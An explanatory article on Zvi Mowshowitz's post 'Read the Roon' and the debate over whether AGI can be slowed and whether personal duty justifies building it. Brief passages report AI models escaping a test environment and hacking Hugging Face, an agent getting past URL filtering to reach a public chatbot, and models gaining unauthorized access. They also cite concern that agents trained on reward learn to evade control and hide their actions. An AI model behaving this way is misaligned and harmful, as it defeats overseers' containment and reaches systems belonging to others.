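# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Read the Roon": an OpenAI employee's claims about AGI, and the replies

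## The post, its author and the OpenAI employee it discusses

"Read the Roon" is a blog post that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 5 March 2024. It records an argument on the social network X about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument began in late February, when roon, a pseudonymous employee of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, wrote that AGI would arrive whatever he or his colleagues did. Some replies were furious. Mowshowitz collected roon's posts and a selection of the replies, added his own comments between them, and said he was mostly trying to preserve the discussion.

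### The people

Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, winning a Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entering the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He took a mathematics degree at Columbia, worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and ran a medical research company that closed in 2015. His blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, began with essays on clear thinking. In April 2020 he started a weekly series on Covid, he recalls, "without realizing what I was doing". AI later replaced Covid as its subject. He now publishes about five posts a week, including a very long digest of the week's AI news and arguments. The latest digest is *AI #197*, published on 3 December 2026.

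Mowshowitz belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Many of its members worry about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Mowshowitz thinks everyone will die unless people solve "a bunch of impossibly hard problems" on the first attempt.

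Roon is a "member of technical staff" at OpenAI. The company gives that title to both engineers and researchers, so it is little guide to his work or seniority. He is something of a celebrity on X. Connor Leahy, his main critic in the exchange, told him that "literally hundreds of thousands of people" follow and listen to him. His posts tend to be short, cryptic and funny, and he plays on their ambiguity. In one that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that people will always think his vague posts are about AGI when they are about love. He was still at OpenAI, under the same pseudonym, in July 2026, when staff of several AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him among the key signatories from OpenAI, along with the company's chief scientist.

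Leahy was then chief executive of Conjecture, a company he had co-founded in March 2022 to work on alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. As a student in 2019, he set out to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 from his dormitory room while OpenAI was holding back the full version. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that aimed to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. By 2023 he had changed course. He signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and pressed governments to halt work on AGI. He included himself when he told roon that people who build dangerous technologies drift towards philosophies that let them do whatever they want: "I know, I was one of them." In 2026 he left Conjecture, which was winding down, to become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development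 of superintelligent AI.

### OpenAI in early 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman (the "Sama" of roon's posts), saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had helped lead an internal revolt over Altman's handling of safety, his push for commercialization and his honesty. Employees and investors then revolted against his removal, and Altman was back in charge by 22 November.

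More than three months later, outsiders still did not know Sutskever's status at OpenAI. He had helped to lead Superalignment, the company's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Mowshowitz writes in the post that he would feel better if he knew Sutskever was back at that work. Readers commenting on Mowshowitz's copy of the post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, found Sutskever's name on a new OpenAI blog post about a lawsuit by Elon Musk. They later found that Altman had told reporters on 8 March, "Nothing to announce today." Sutskever left in May. Roon told the public that it had no say over AGI shortly after his own employer had fought a very public battle over who controlled the company.

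### Terms of the argument

Capabilities work is research that makes AI systems able to do more. Writers on AI risk usually contrast it with alignment work, and many want less of the first and more of the second. The line between them is blurry, since training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both better behaved and a better product. During the same week, roon rejected the distinction, writing that anyone who accepts it becomes "mind killed", rationalist slang for someone whose loyalties have replaced thinking. Mowshowitz partly agreed, writing that all alignment work probably advances capabilities too and that much capabilities work helps with alignment. But he thought a researcher could still ask whether a particular project improves people's understanding and control of AI faster than it improves AI's capabilities.

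Race dynamics are the competitive pressure that makes each developer unwilling to slow down while others continue. Tolga Bilge, who replied to roon, gave the usual explanation, which is that AGI could make so much money that companies will push ahead with little regard for the risks. On this account, if OpenAI paused, a less responsible company would take its place and capital would follow.

If Bilge is right, that is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown, in which one developer slows or stops without any agreement that others will. It is a much weaker objection to a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers or countries slow together under an agreement or law, and Bilge himself concluded that governments should step in. Much of the quarrel with roon comes from people confusing the two. A person can believe that OpenAI could not prevent AGI by stopping its own work and still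 reject the claim that nobody could prevent it.

The AI companies have since taken up the same distinction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The letter that roon signed in July 2026 is more cautious. According to Fortune (2026), it asks Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools with which the world could "pace" development, but it asks no company to slow down now. It singles out the danger of AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. A signatory could therefore want the tools for slowing development to exist without wanting anyone to use them yet.

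The last term is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible. Roon rejected the label during the exchange, though his job at OpenAI and his firm advice to stop worrying could easily have suggested that it fit. He said he was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win", meaning leaving the future to whatever spreads best, whether good or bad.

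### How the exchange unfolded

Mowshowitz dates roon's first statement only to "last week", which puts it in the last days of February. The first replies included one from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and one from Leahy. Leahy thanked roon for saying it "how it is" but drew the opposite conclusion, that people now had to do something about it.

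An irritated roon complained that accounts with pause-button emojis were harassing him, and said his point had been that people should save their anxiety for things they can control. Leahy then wrote a much harsher thread about what he saw as a habit of submission in roon and in San Francisco's technology culture. In a gracious reply, roon said his creed was to find one's duty and do it without fretting about the outcome. Leahy responded with an essay in seven numbered parts and a coda, full of shamans, demons and underworlds. It had drawn 450,000 views by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it. When roon shared the essay with his followers, he commented, "He kinda cooked my ass."

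Mowshowitz published the post on 5 March. Two days later roon answered again, at greater length and more seriously. Mowshowitz added the answer to the post, marked it as an edit, and put his own responses between the paragraphs. Anyone who read the post by email on the day it went out missed this answer, which is roon's most developed defence of himself. The edit also leaves the exchange a little lopsided, because it includes Mowshowitz's objections to that defence but no further reply from Leahy.

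### Whose words are whose

Most of the post is quotation. Each quoted passage opens with the speaker's name, but Mowshowitz's own comments are unlabeled and often run only a sentence or two between long quotations. Readers can therefore easily credit him with things he only quoted. For example, the line "It's time for governments to step in" is Bilge's. In a milder comment directly below it, Mowshowitz says only that giving up on control is the opposite of what the situation needs. Near the end, he does write that people could take regulatory and legal action "if necessary".

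Mowshowitz likes Leahy's portrait of San Francisco, a city that he says feels alien and hostile to him even though so many of the best people live there, but he does not discuss Leahy's description of roon as a spiritual corpse. Before the seven-part essay, he warns that things are about to get "weirder" and tells many of his readers to skip it.

Mowshowitz's paraphrases should also be read with some care. He introduces roon's first statement as advice to "spend your final days with your loved ones" and hope that it all works out. But roon doesn't mention final days in any of the posts Mowshowitz then quotes. He tells people to worry about their parents and their marriages instead of AI timelines, which is much less apocalyptic.

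Mowshowitz says on the page describing his blog that he corrects typos in quoted text, moves paragraph breaks and condenses for length, usually without marking the change. He tells readers to check the original where it matters, but that is not always possible here. Bilge mentioned during the exchange that one of roon's replies had already disappeared, and roon said that he deletes posts when the risk of misunderstanding is high, adding that people who take screenshots of them are antisocial. One commenter objected that Mowshowitz had left the word "half" out of roon's remark about how many of his colleagues could die without preventing AGI, and argued that the omission changed the meaning. The current text includes the word, so Mowshowitz presumably put it back.

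For a similar reason, the version to cite is the one on Substack, the newsletter platform Mowshowitz treats as his main outlet. The stored text of the LessWrong copy keeps his commentary but is missing most of the quoted posts. At one point, "Roon's reaction:" is followed directly by Mowshowitz's verdict on the reaction, with the reaction itself missing.

### A "Worthy Opponent"

Mowshowitz opens the post by calling roon "one of the few candidates for a Worthy Opponent" on AI capabilities, existential risk and what to do about them. He means "Opponent" seriously, because he thinks the effort to build AGI could end in everyone's death, and roon works for a company making that effort. He considers roon worthy mostly because of his conduct. In Mowshowitz's view, roon thinks, plainly prefers good outcomes to bad ones, takes on the actual questions where others deny them or hide, and is willing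 to call idiots idiots whichever camp they belong to. Mowshowitz also finds him a lot of fun to read.

The word "few" implies criticism of everyone else. Mowshowitz has long been frustrated by well-meaning technologists who, as he describes them, oppose on principle anything that might slow AI and dismiss every safety concern. An OpenAI employee who calls alignment research vital and tells Leahy, a fierce critic, to keep furthering his cause stands out from them.

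Even so, Mowshowitz judges some of roon's arguments for pressing ahead good, some bad and "many absurd". He repeatedly criticises roon for taking something true about how a person ought to live and drawing conclusions it can't support. For example, people do excellent things when they are free to do the work that comes naturally to them, but Mowshowitz points out that such work is not necessarily good to do.

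Mowshowitz's respect for roon makes him a generous reader. Roon wrote that whenever he had worried about the release of an AI system, he had gone to OpenAI's leadership, and each time he had been "wrong to worry". Mowshowitz presumes this means the company dealt with the problem. It could equally mean that there had never been a problem, or that somebody senior had persuaded him not to worry, and the post gives no details that would show which is true.

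Mowshowitz is less indulgent of the statement that started the discussion. He agrees that idle anxiety is useless and that most people on Earth neither can nor should try to steer AGI, so he considers roon's advice sound for them. But he objects to concluding from this that all anxiety about AGI is idle because nobody has any control. He thinks it is good to tell people not to waste time worrying over what they cannot affect, but bad to tell them that "no one can impact this."

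## The claim that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does

### What roon wrote

In the first of two short posts, Roon wrote that things were accelerating and that "Pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi imo." He called worrying about timelines (how soon AGI will arrive) "idle anxiety, outside your control". He told people to be anxious about "stupid mortal things" instead, such as whether their parents hate them.

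In the second post, Roon wrote that his working at OpenAI should make this even clearer. He said AGI would still happen even if he, Altman and "half my colleagues" dropped dead. He then added the line that drew most of the criticism, "If I don't feel any control everyone else certainly shouldn't."

In the first post, Roon mainly predicted that the course the AI companies were already on would lead to AGI. Someone can agree with that and still think the companies could change course. Roon made the broader claim about control only in the second post, and he based it on what would happen if certain people died.

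Mowshowitz paraphrased this as the view that AGI was inevitable and that "nothing could stop it". Those words, like "final days", are his and not roon's. The paraphrase fits roon's tone, since telling everyone that they have even less control than he does is close to saying that nothing can be done. But the claim that AGI would still happen if these people died is weaker than the claim that nothing could stop it, and much easier to defend.

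The missing "half" made roon's claim harder to interpret. The Nonlinear Library, a service that turns forum posts into audio, preserved the text of *Read the Roon* as of 5 March 2024, which has roon saying "I and my colleagues". The reader who spotted the mistake explained that, without "half", roon seems to mean that someone else would build AGI if everyone at OpenAI died, whereas with it he seems to mean that OpenAI is already so close to AGI that the survivors would finish building it.

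In the posts that Mowshowitz collected, roon did not say whether he meant that someone else would build AGI or that OpenAI's remaining staff would finish it. The first would mean that OpenAI would achieve little by stopping. The second only describes how well the company could cope with losing staff. Half the workforce may well reach AGI if it still has its computers, money and instructions, but a full workforce whose board or government has told it to stop is in a very different position.

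### From one employee to everybody

Laid out in steps, the argument that people objected to goes like this:

1. One person, even a well-placed one, cannot stop AGI.
2. So nobody can stop it.
3. So all worry about it is idle.

It is partly reasonable to infer that nobody has influence from the fact that one insider has none. An insider usually has more influence than an outsider, so if the insider has none, the outsider presumably has none either. This reasoning works as long as we consider people one at a time, though even then a senator or an official who controls chip exports may have more say over OpenAI than most of its engineers do.

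Roon's argument fails once people act together, as voters do when they decide an election that none of them could decide alone. Roon had seen this at his own company three months earlier, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. No single employee could have overruled the board, but the employees revolted together, with investors behind them, and Altman was back within days. The same staff could in principle refuse to train a model. They might not, but roon's argument was about whether anyone has control, and he had shown only that he didn't have it alone.

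The last step is weak too. Even if nobody could prevent AGI, people might still affect when it arrives, who builds it and how well the builders can control it, which is what people who fear existential risk mostly worry about. Roon's first post was about timelines, so he may have meant only that it is pointless to fret about the date. If so, his advice was sensible, but he worded it in a way that almost guaranteed people would misunderstand it.

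### Four replies

PauseAI disputed the conclusion that AGI is inevitable, writing that it requires "hordes of engineers with million dollar paychecks", an unrestricted supply chain for extremely complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies gamble with its future. Somebody could withhold any of these. This is a sound answer to "nothing could stop it", though showing that AGI could be stopped falls well short of showing that anyone will stop it.

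Simeon, another critic on X, denied the starting premise. He wrote that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people were at the forefront, that OpenAI had a lead of more than a year, and that any one of those people could change the timeline. If haste led to disaster, he said, they would have blood on their hands. He offered no evidence for the number, and later events cast doubt on the claim. Sutskever, who would surely have been on any such list, left in May 2024. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when, as Axios reported, its leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. Perhaps it would have come sooner had he stayed, but there is no way to know.

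Bilge accepted roon's point "as it applies to OpenAI" and looked to governments to solve the coordination problem. Leahy also took roon at his word and wanted people to act "instead of rolling over and feeling sorry for ourselves".

Bilge's reply is the best in the exchange because it works even if roon is right about his own company. But it runs into the same difficulty between countries, since a government can restrain its own companies but not another country's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made that objection in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remedy would then be an agreement between countries, which is harder to get than a law.

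### What roon said he meant

Roon soon retreated from the broad claim without saying so. He wrote that it was fine to watch "the dance of the gods" but not good to fret about the outcome, and he complained that political culture treats generalized anxiety as a civic duty. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that God finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals gum up the plans of false demiurges, and cited *The Lord of the Rings*.

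Roon was more direct with Leahy, telling him that he was "obviously not powerless", that his students weren't either, and that roon was not asking him to give in "even a little". This is hard to square with telling everyone else that they certainly shouldn't feel any control. By this point roon was making a different argument, that most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, whether a gamma ray burst will end mankind, or whether electing the wrong candidate will doom the Earth to global warming.

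His examples don't belong together. Nobody can do anything about a gamma ray burst, but an election is a very clear case of an outcome that a group controls even though no individual does.

Mowshowitz called the reply "very good" and, in discussing it, separated the good message (don't fret over what you can't affect) from the bad one (no one can affect this). He thought people should keep only as much anxiety as they need to find and take the most useful actions. He counted himself, roon and many of his readers among those who could improve the odds, and he suspected that roon could slow AGI if he tried.

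It is unclear who belongs in the group. Mowshowitz would exclude most people. But a person who follows the good message too faithfully could end up acting on the bad one, because the government action that Bilge wanted depends partly on voters caring about it, and each voter has some influence, however small.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Events at OpenAI two and a half years later partly tested this claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement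 learning run was still on hold.

The pause was far from total. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products did too. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how long the delays were. It released Astra about two weeks after the announcement.

The next stoppage followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked its own system to look for more holes. ChatGPT and the service through which other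 companies use OpenAI's models kept running during the pause.

These episodes count against the idea that nobody has any control. OpenAI's leaders decided to stop some of their most important work, and it stopped. Some of the staff now also have a limited power to stop work. Under the August rules, when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

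The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company can delay AGI. The first lasted two weeks, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they will delay anything. They also don't show that OpenAI would let a competitor get ahead for the sake of the public. Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "Safety is the product", because a company selling unreliable AI will not last long. On that view, OpenAI paused in its own commercial interest.

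Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had taken steps to pause training. But Anthropic had discovered unauthorized access by its own models during testing, so it had its own reasons to pause and may not have been following OpenAI's example. Still, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

### Whether one company can slow the others

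In late July, days before the letter on pacing AI development appeared with his name on it, roon wrote that he "would likely press that magic button" if a global slowdown in capabilities could be coordinated that day. In 2024 he had told people that the matter was out of their hands. He now wanted a way to slow down, but still seemed to regard it as close to fantasy.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, objected to the word "magic". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes him: "Buttons that achieve partial slowdowns exist and are not magic." He added that every lab has "a unilateral slowdown button", and that pressing it would also slow the lab's competitors. He did not think the heads of the labs were eager to press it. He had talked with several of them over the years and found them very competitive, each believing the world would be safest if he reached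 AGI first.

Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), argued that one lab's button would slow the rest because when one person or lab stops, it becomes easier for others to stop too. He denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If continuing is dangerous enough, a lab is better off stopping even when its rivals don't. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached that point, but he was "a lot less confident" of that than he had been two weeks earlier.

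In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander shared Irving's dislike of the word "magic". He recalled that sceptics had once said AI would need magical amounts of money and computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. But he also shared roon's scepticism about a unilateral slowdown, estimating that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%.

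He thought even that was optimistic, because it assumed that the company could keep its researchers and computing power out of the race. More likely, the researchers would join competitors and the cloud providers would find other customers. Progress might even speed up, because the leading project would have more talent and computing power, and the most safety-conscious company would have lost its influence. Alexander would rather the company stayed in business, publicly promised to slow down if its competitors did, lobbied for an agreement and worked on ways to verify one.

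Alexander's 10% is a guess, and it assumes that the other companies would absorb the departing company's people and carry on. Irving disputes this, expecting at least some of them to slow down. The pauses of 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI never left the race.

A coordinated slowdown could delay AGI much more than one company's departure would. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AGI is 24 months away at the field's current speed. If one company leaves and the field continues at 90% of that speed, AGI takes 24 ÷ 0.9, or about 26.7 months, a delay of less than three months. If a coordinated slowdown halves everyone's speed, AGI takes 24 ÷ 0.5, or 48 months. If the field spends a year at full speed while the slowdown is negotiated, the remaining 12 months of work take 24, and AGI arrives after 36 months.

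Irving's case would fall in between. If one company quit and enough others slowed down in response that the whole field dropped to 70% of its speed, reaching AGI would take about 34 months, nearly as long as under the late agreement.

Even the smallest of these delays, 2.7 months, could matter. Alexander writes in the same article that a six-month pause near the end, when AI is good enough to help with alignment research, would provide a lot of breathing room, and 2.7 months is almost half of that. But AGI still arrives in all of these examples. To prevent it, governments would have to withhold the things on PauseAI's list for as long as anyone wanted to build AGI.

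## Whether personal duty justifies building AGI

Even if AGI would arrive without roon, he still has to explain why he helps build it. He told Leahy that the work was his duty. Leahy had accused people like him of submitting to powerful forces because that is easier than admitting they have a choice.

Roon's creed, which he called simple and several thousand years old, was to "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome". He said he had found his duty and had been doing it long before the market rewarded him.

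Roon rejected e/acc in the same reply, and so gave up the easiest defence of his job, the e/acc claim that faster AI is good in itself. The only defence he offered instead was that he was "generally optimistic about AI technology". He wrote much more about not fretting, saying that constant worry about cosmic matters comes from too little spirituality and that even alignment researchers work best when they play with a problem instead of driving themselves with neurosis. This is sensible advice about how to work, but it would help someone doing harmful work just as much.

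Two other people on X had already briefly discussed the same question. A user called Anton wrote that fate will punish people who have a role to play in history and don't see it through. Another, Alignment Perspectives, replied that fate may punish them even more if they see it through out of arrogance. Anton answered, "Yeah it be that way."

### Leahy's essay without the demons

Leahy asks readers to replace the spirits and gods in his essay with words such as society, software, coordination and emotion. Once they do, the essay is fairly easy to follow.

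The Valley is ordinary life. People enter the Underworld when they start studying the forces that influence them without their noticing, such as ideologies, institutions and incentives. Shamans have learned to work with some of these forces, and most stop there, satisfied with what they can do. The few who keep going discover that spirits never existed, because "spirit" was only a name for whatever they didn't yet understand. The big social forces that Leahy calls gods do exist, but they work mechanically, and someone who understands the mechanism can act on it.

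Leahy thinks roon stopped too early, once he felt calm. Leahy wrote that feeling good about the world is not the same as the world being good. Many bad things make people feel better, so roon's peace of mind is no evidence that his work is good.

Leahy also thinks roon has handed his agency to a "malignant emergent psychic megafauna", meaning the Bay Area's culture and the rewards that come with it. Nobody runs this culture, and he writes that roon's managers may be perfectly nice people and still pass on its demands. He considers this kind of submission the better choice for 99% of people in most situations, because many who try to think everything through for themselves go crazy. But he expects more of roon, who is brilliant and has a huge audience.

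This is the weakest part of the essay. Leahy's evidence is that roon is optimistic, that he was optimistic before there was money in it, and that OpenAI's leaders can easily reassure him. All of that would also be true of someone who had thought carefully about AI and concluded it was going well. Leahy also says that roon's spirituality is, "by your own admission", that of a man just following orders. Roon had said he found the duty himself, and had not admitted to following orders.

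Leahy's argument is stronger at the end of the essay, where he takes roon at his word. If people choose their own duties, he argues, duty is "a morality that can justify anything". A chemist at a cigarette company could find his duty and do it without worrying about the outcome, even though the outcome is what is wrong with cigarettes. Leahy also asks where the wish to do the work came from. A person may sincerely feel that he chose his duty when his friends, employer and salary largely determined the choice.

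But Leahy's own advice has the same defect. In the coda he says he wants people "to be better, to care, to become powerful, to act". The founder of an AGI company who wants to keep the technology out of worse hands could say he is doing all four. An engineer can't use either man's creed to decide whether to build AGI without some view about what AGI is likely to do.

### Keil's objection

Christian Keil, who joined the thread after roon shared the essay, wrote that Leahy had shown why roon's worldview would be bad if it were wrong. He added, "But he never says why you're wrong, just that you are." Roon replied, "Yes."

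Leahy agreed too, and seemed delighted that somebody had spotted it. He said he had addressed the habit of mind that he believed was causing roon's mistakes, because he expected roon to change his view of AI if roon reasoned better about his own reasoning. He had not tried to show that roon was mistaken about AI, he said, because he couldn't do that in one post and had done it many times elsewhere.

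This is a big concession, because explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and if AGI is as promising as roon thinks, his calm and dedication are virtues. But Keil's objection doesn't refute the point about self-chosen duties. If roon is right about AI but would have carried on just as cheerfully had the work been dangerous, he has been lucky, and the way he decides is still flawed.

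Keil summarized the dispute as two positions. Roon believes that the main forces shaping the world operate above individual intention and action, which makes duty more important. Leahy believes that clever people who accept painful truths will see that the world is a machine they can deliberately alter. Mowshowitz replied that both are "obviously" true. He wrote that people have to understand how the large forces work to influence them, and that they won't be doing it alone.

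Mowshowitz's answer is less even-handed than it looks. When he restates roon's position, he keeps the part about large forces but replaces the part about duty with the need to understand those forces well enough to improve matters. That is very close to the point Leahy had made in mythological terms.

### Marriage, Arjuna and the bomb

On 7 March roon defended his position more fully. He sympathised with Leahy's wish for the world to be good but denied that he was following orders. Duty, or dharma, he said, is "how great action works in an uncertain world". He argued that Leahy must have weighed other options before starting Conjecture, and presumably didn't spend every minute afterwards reconsidering. He compared this to choosing a life partner, which people don't rethink each time someone attractive walks past. Roon thought that action will fail if people constantly need evidence to continue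 it, and that this is why the greatest startups look like cults.

Mowshowitz agreed with most of this. In his view, someone who takes on a great work should debate whether it is the right one, commit, and reconsider only when circumstances change and "sufficiently powerful new information" arrives. But he thought some projects need far more reconsideration than others. He said people should stay with a life partner "almost no matter what", and put both building AGI and trying to stop it at the opposite end of the scale, so his rule applies to Leahy as much as to roon.

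He gave two reasons for the difference: some great works can more obviously do harm as well as good, and some teach people more along the way. A third reason, which he didn't give, is that constantly reconsidering a marriage harms it, since trust is a large part of what makes a marriage good, whereas an AI model trains equally well whether or not its engineers debate training it.

Roon's next example came from the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the warrior Arjuna loses heart before a battle against his own relatives and the god Krishna persuades him to fight. Roon wrote that Arjuna must fight "because it is the right thing to do". Mowshowitz had never read the Gita, and what he looked up about it made him suspicious. He found that it combined four separate arguments: that the soul can't die, that the other side started it, that the war has to end, and that Krishna said so.

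Roon hadn't relied on any of the four. His version has a simpler problem, which is that it assumes the battle is right when Arjuna wants to know whether it is. Arjuna also gets his answer from a god, while an OpenAI engineer has to get his from himself or his colleagues. The engineer could instead let a trusted, more farseeing person define his duty, which roon calls honourable in some cases. If that person is his employer, this is close to following orders.

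The last example was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Roon wrote that Oppenheimer had to build it despite the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and that if he had dithered he would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans". Mowshowitz replied that, as he understood it, the Germans never got close, and that senior military leaders saw Russia as the real enemy all along.

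In fairness to roon, the scientists who started the project couldn't have known how badly the German effort would go. But by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb on the way, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because his reason for being there had gone. He had committed himself fully and then changed course when the facts changed, as Mowshowitz's rule requires. Almost everyone else stayed, which shows how rarely people manage this. The person who has to judge whether new information is powerful enough has already committed, and has friends, a salary and several years of work as reasons to stay.

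Mowshowitz mostly agrees with roon about commitment and disagrees with him about AGI. Roon was arguing against people who constantly demand evidence, which neither of his critics had done. Roon didn't say what evidence would make him stop. Mowshowitz didn't say what evidence should count as powerful enough either, so someone could easily accept his rule and never use it.

### Roon's defence in late 2024

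That winter roon debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and thinks AI is quite likely to end in disaster. The Cognitive Revolution podcast republished the debate on 28 December 2024 as *roon's Heroic Duty*. When Shapira asked about duty, roon said he didn't necessarily endorse everything he had written to Leahy. He said he was young and his philosophy was still "plastic".

He then explained the creed with an example from research. Nobody knows in advance whether an ambitious project will work, and a researcher who worries about it all day may be unable to commit fully to the project. This is true, but the example is about fear of failure, and Leahy was afraid of what would happen if the project succeeded.

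Roon didn't want to put a number on the risk, so Shapira offered him ranges. Jan Leike had put the risk at 10% to 90% while he was at OpenAI, and Roon said he was definitely below 10%. Asked whether he was above 1%, Roon first said it depended on the day, then settled on "likely less than 1%, but certainly, like, nonzero".

That figure covers only doom as Shapira defined it, the loss of most or all of the value in human life. Near the end of the debate, roon said he had excluded other outcomes that worried him, including a military dictatorship that runs on AI and a future in which one group of AIs imposes its values for a very long time. Many people would call either outcome an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, so his estimate of existential risk in the usual sense may well be higher than 1%.

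Roon gave several reasons for optimism. Language models learn human ideas of good behaviour from the text they train on, so they start out fairly benevolent. Companies test them before release. Many powerful AIs will exist at once and keep one another in check, much as trading firms exploit each other's mistakes. It also matters that "the good guys" build the strongest systems first, so that friendly AIs can repair security holes before terrorists use them. Roon admitted that this last reason sounded "kind of stupid or cliche". He also compared the whole plan to balancing on several razor wires, which is hard to reconcile with a 99% chance of avoiding total disaster.

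Some of what Roon said is now out of date. He told Shapira that researchers had to try very hard to manipulate models into misbehaving, and that the models weren't trying to break out of their environments. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face.

The argument about good guys has a different weakness. Every company can use it, but the world can need at most one of them to finish first. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction that he is always suspicious of reasoning that starts by sorting people into good guys and bad guys, because people often fail to question where they have put themselves.

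Shapira conceded that pressing ahead makes sense for someone who puts the risk of doom at around 1%. He didn't need to, because a low risk doesn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose that doom means everybody dies, that a delay would halve the risk, and that AGI would prevent a quarter of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. One per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million, so the delay would save 40 million lives on average, but each year of it would mean 15 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. The delay would be worth it if it lasted less than 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7 years, and it could last longer if future generations count. The halving and the quarter are invented, and other numbers could easily reverse the answer. Besides thinking the risk is low, Roon would have to believe that waiting does little to reduce it, or that waiting is impossible. He did tell Shapira that it was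 "too late" to pause.

By this stage Roon's argument depended very little on duty. He was defending his job with a forecast about what AI would do and who would build it first, a subject Leahy had left out of his essay.

### Whether to join the labs or leave them

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more careful version of roon's argument. He said the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others, and added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By then, some people who thought AI was far more dangerous than roon had thought it in 2024 were deciding whether to work with the labs at all, and they reached opposite conclusions.

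While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded an alignment research centre. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He calls these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They aren't directly comparable with roon's figure, since the two men were estimating different things. Still, a person who accepts 15% within three years would see the job very differently from a person who accepts less than 1%.

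Christiano expects that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than people have made in most of a decade. He also worries that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. He doesn't think anyone in the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He is joining because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

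He will sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee. Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. That gives him much more power than roon has. But the danger that worries Christiano most could arise inside the company, while AI systems are improving their successors and before there is anything to release.

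A month later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave the opposite advice in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admits that for years he believed whatever would let him "keep doing the work I loved". Leahy had been trying to make the same point to roon, but it is more convincing from Bengio because he is describing himself.

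Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects both the argument that America must build AGI before China and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally.

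Bengio also draws a different lesson from the atomic bomb than roon, who saw a scientist forced to act before the enemy did. Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put the bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

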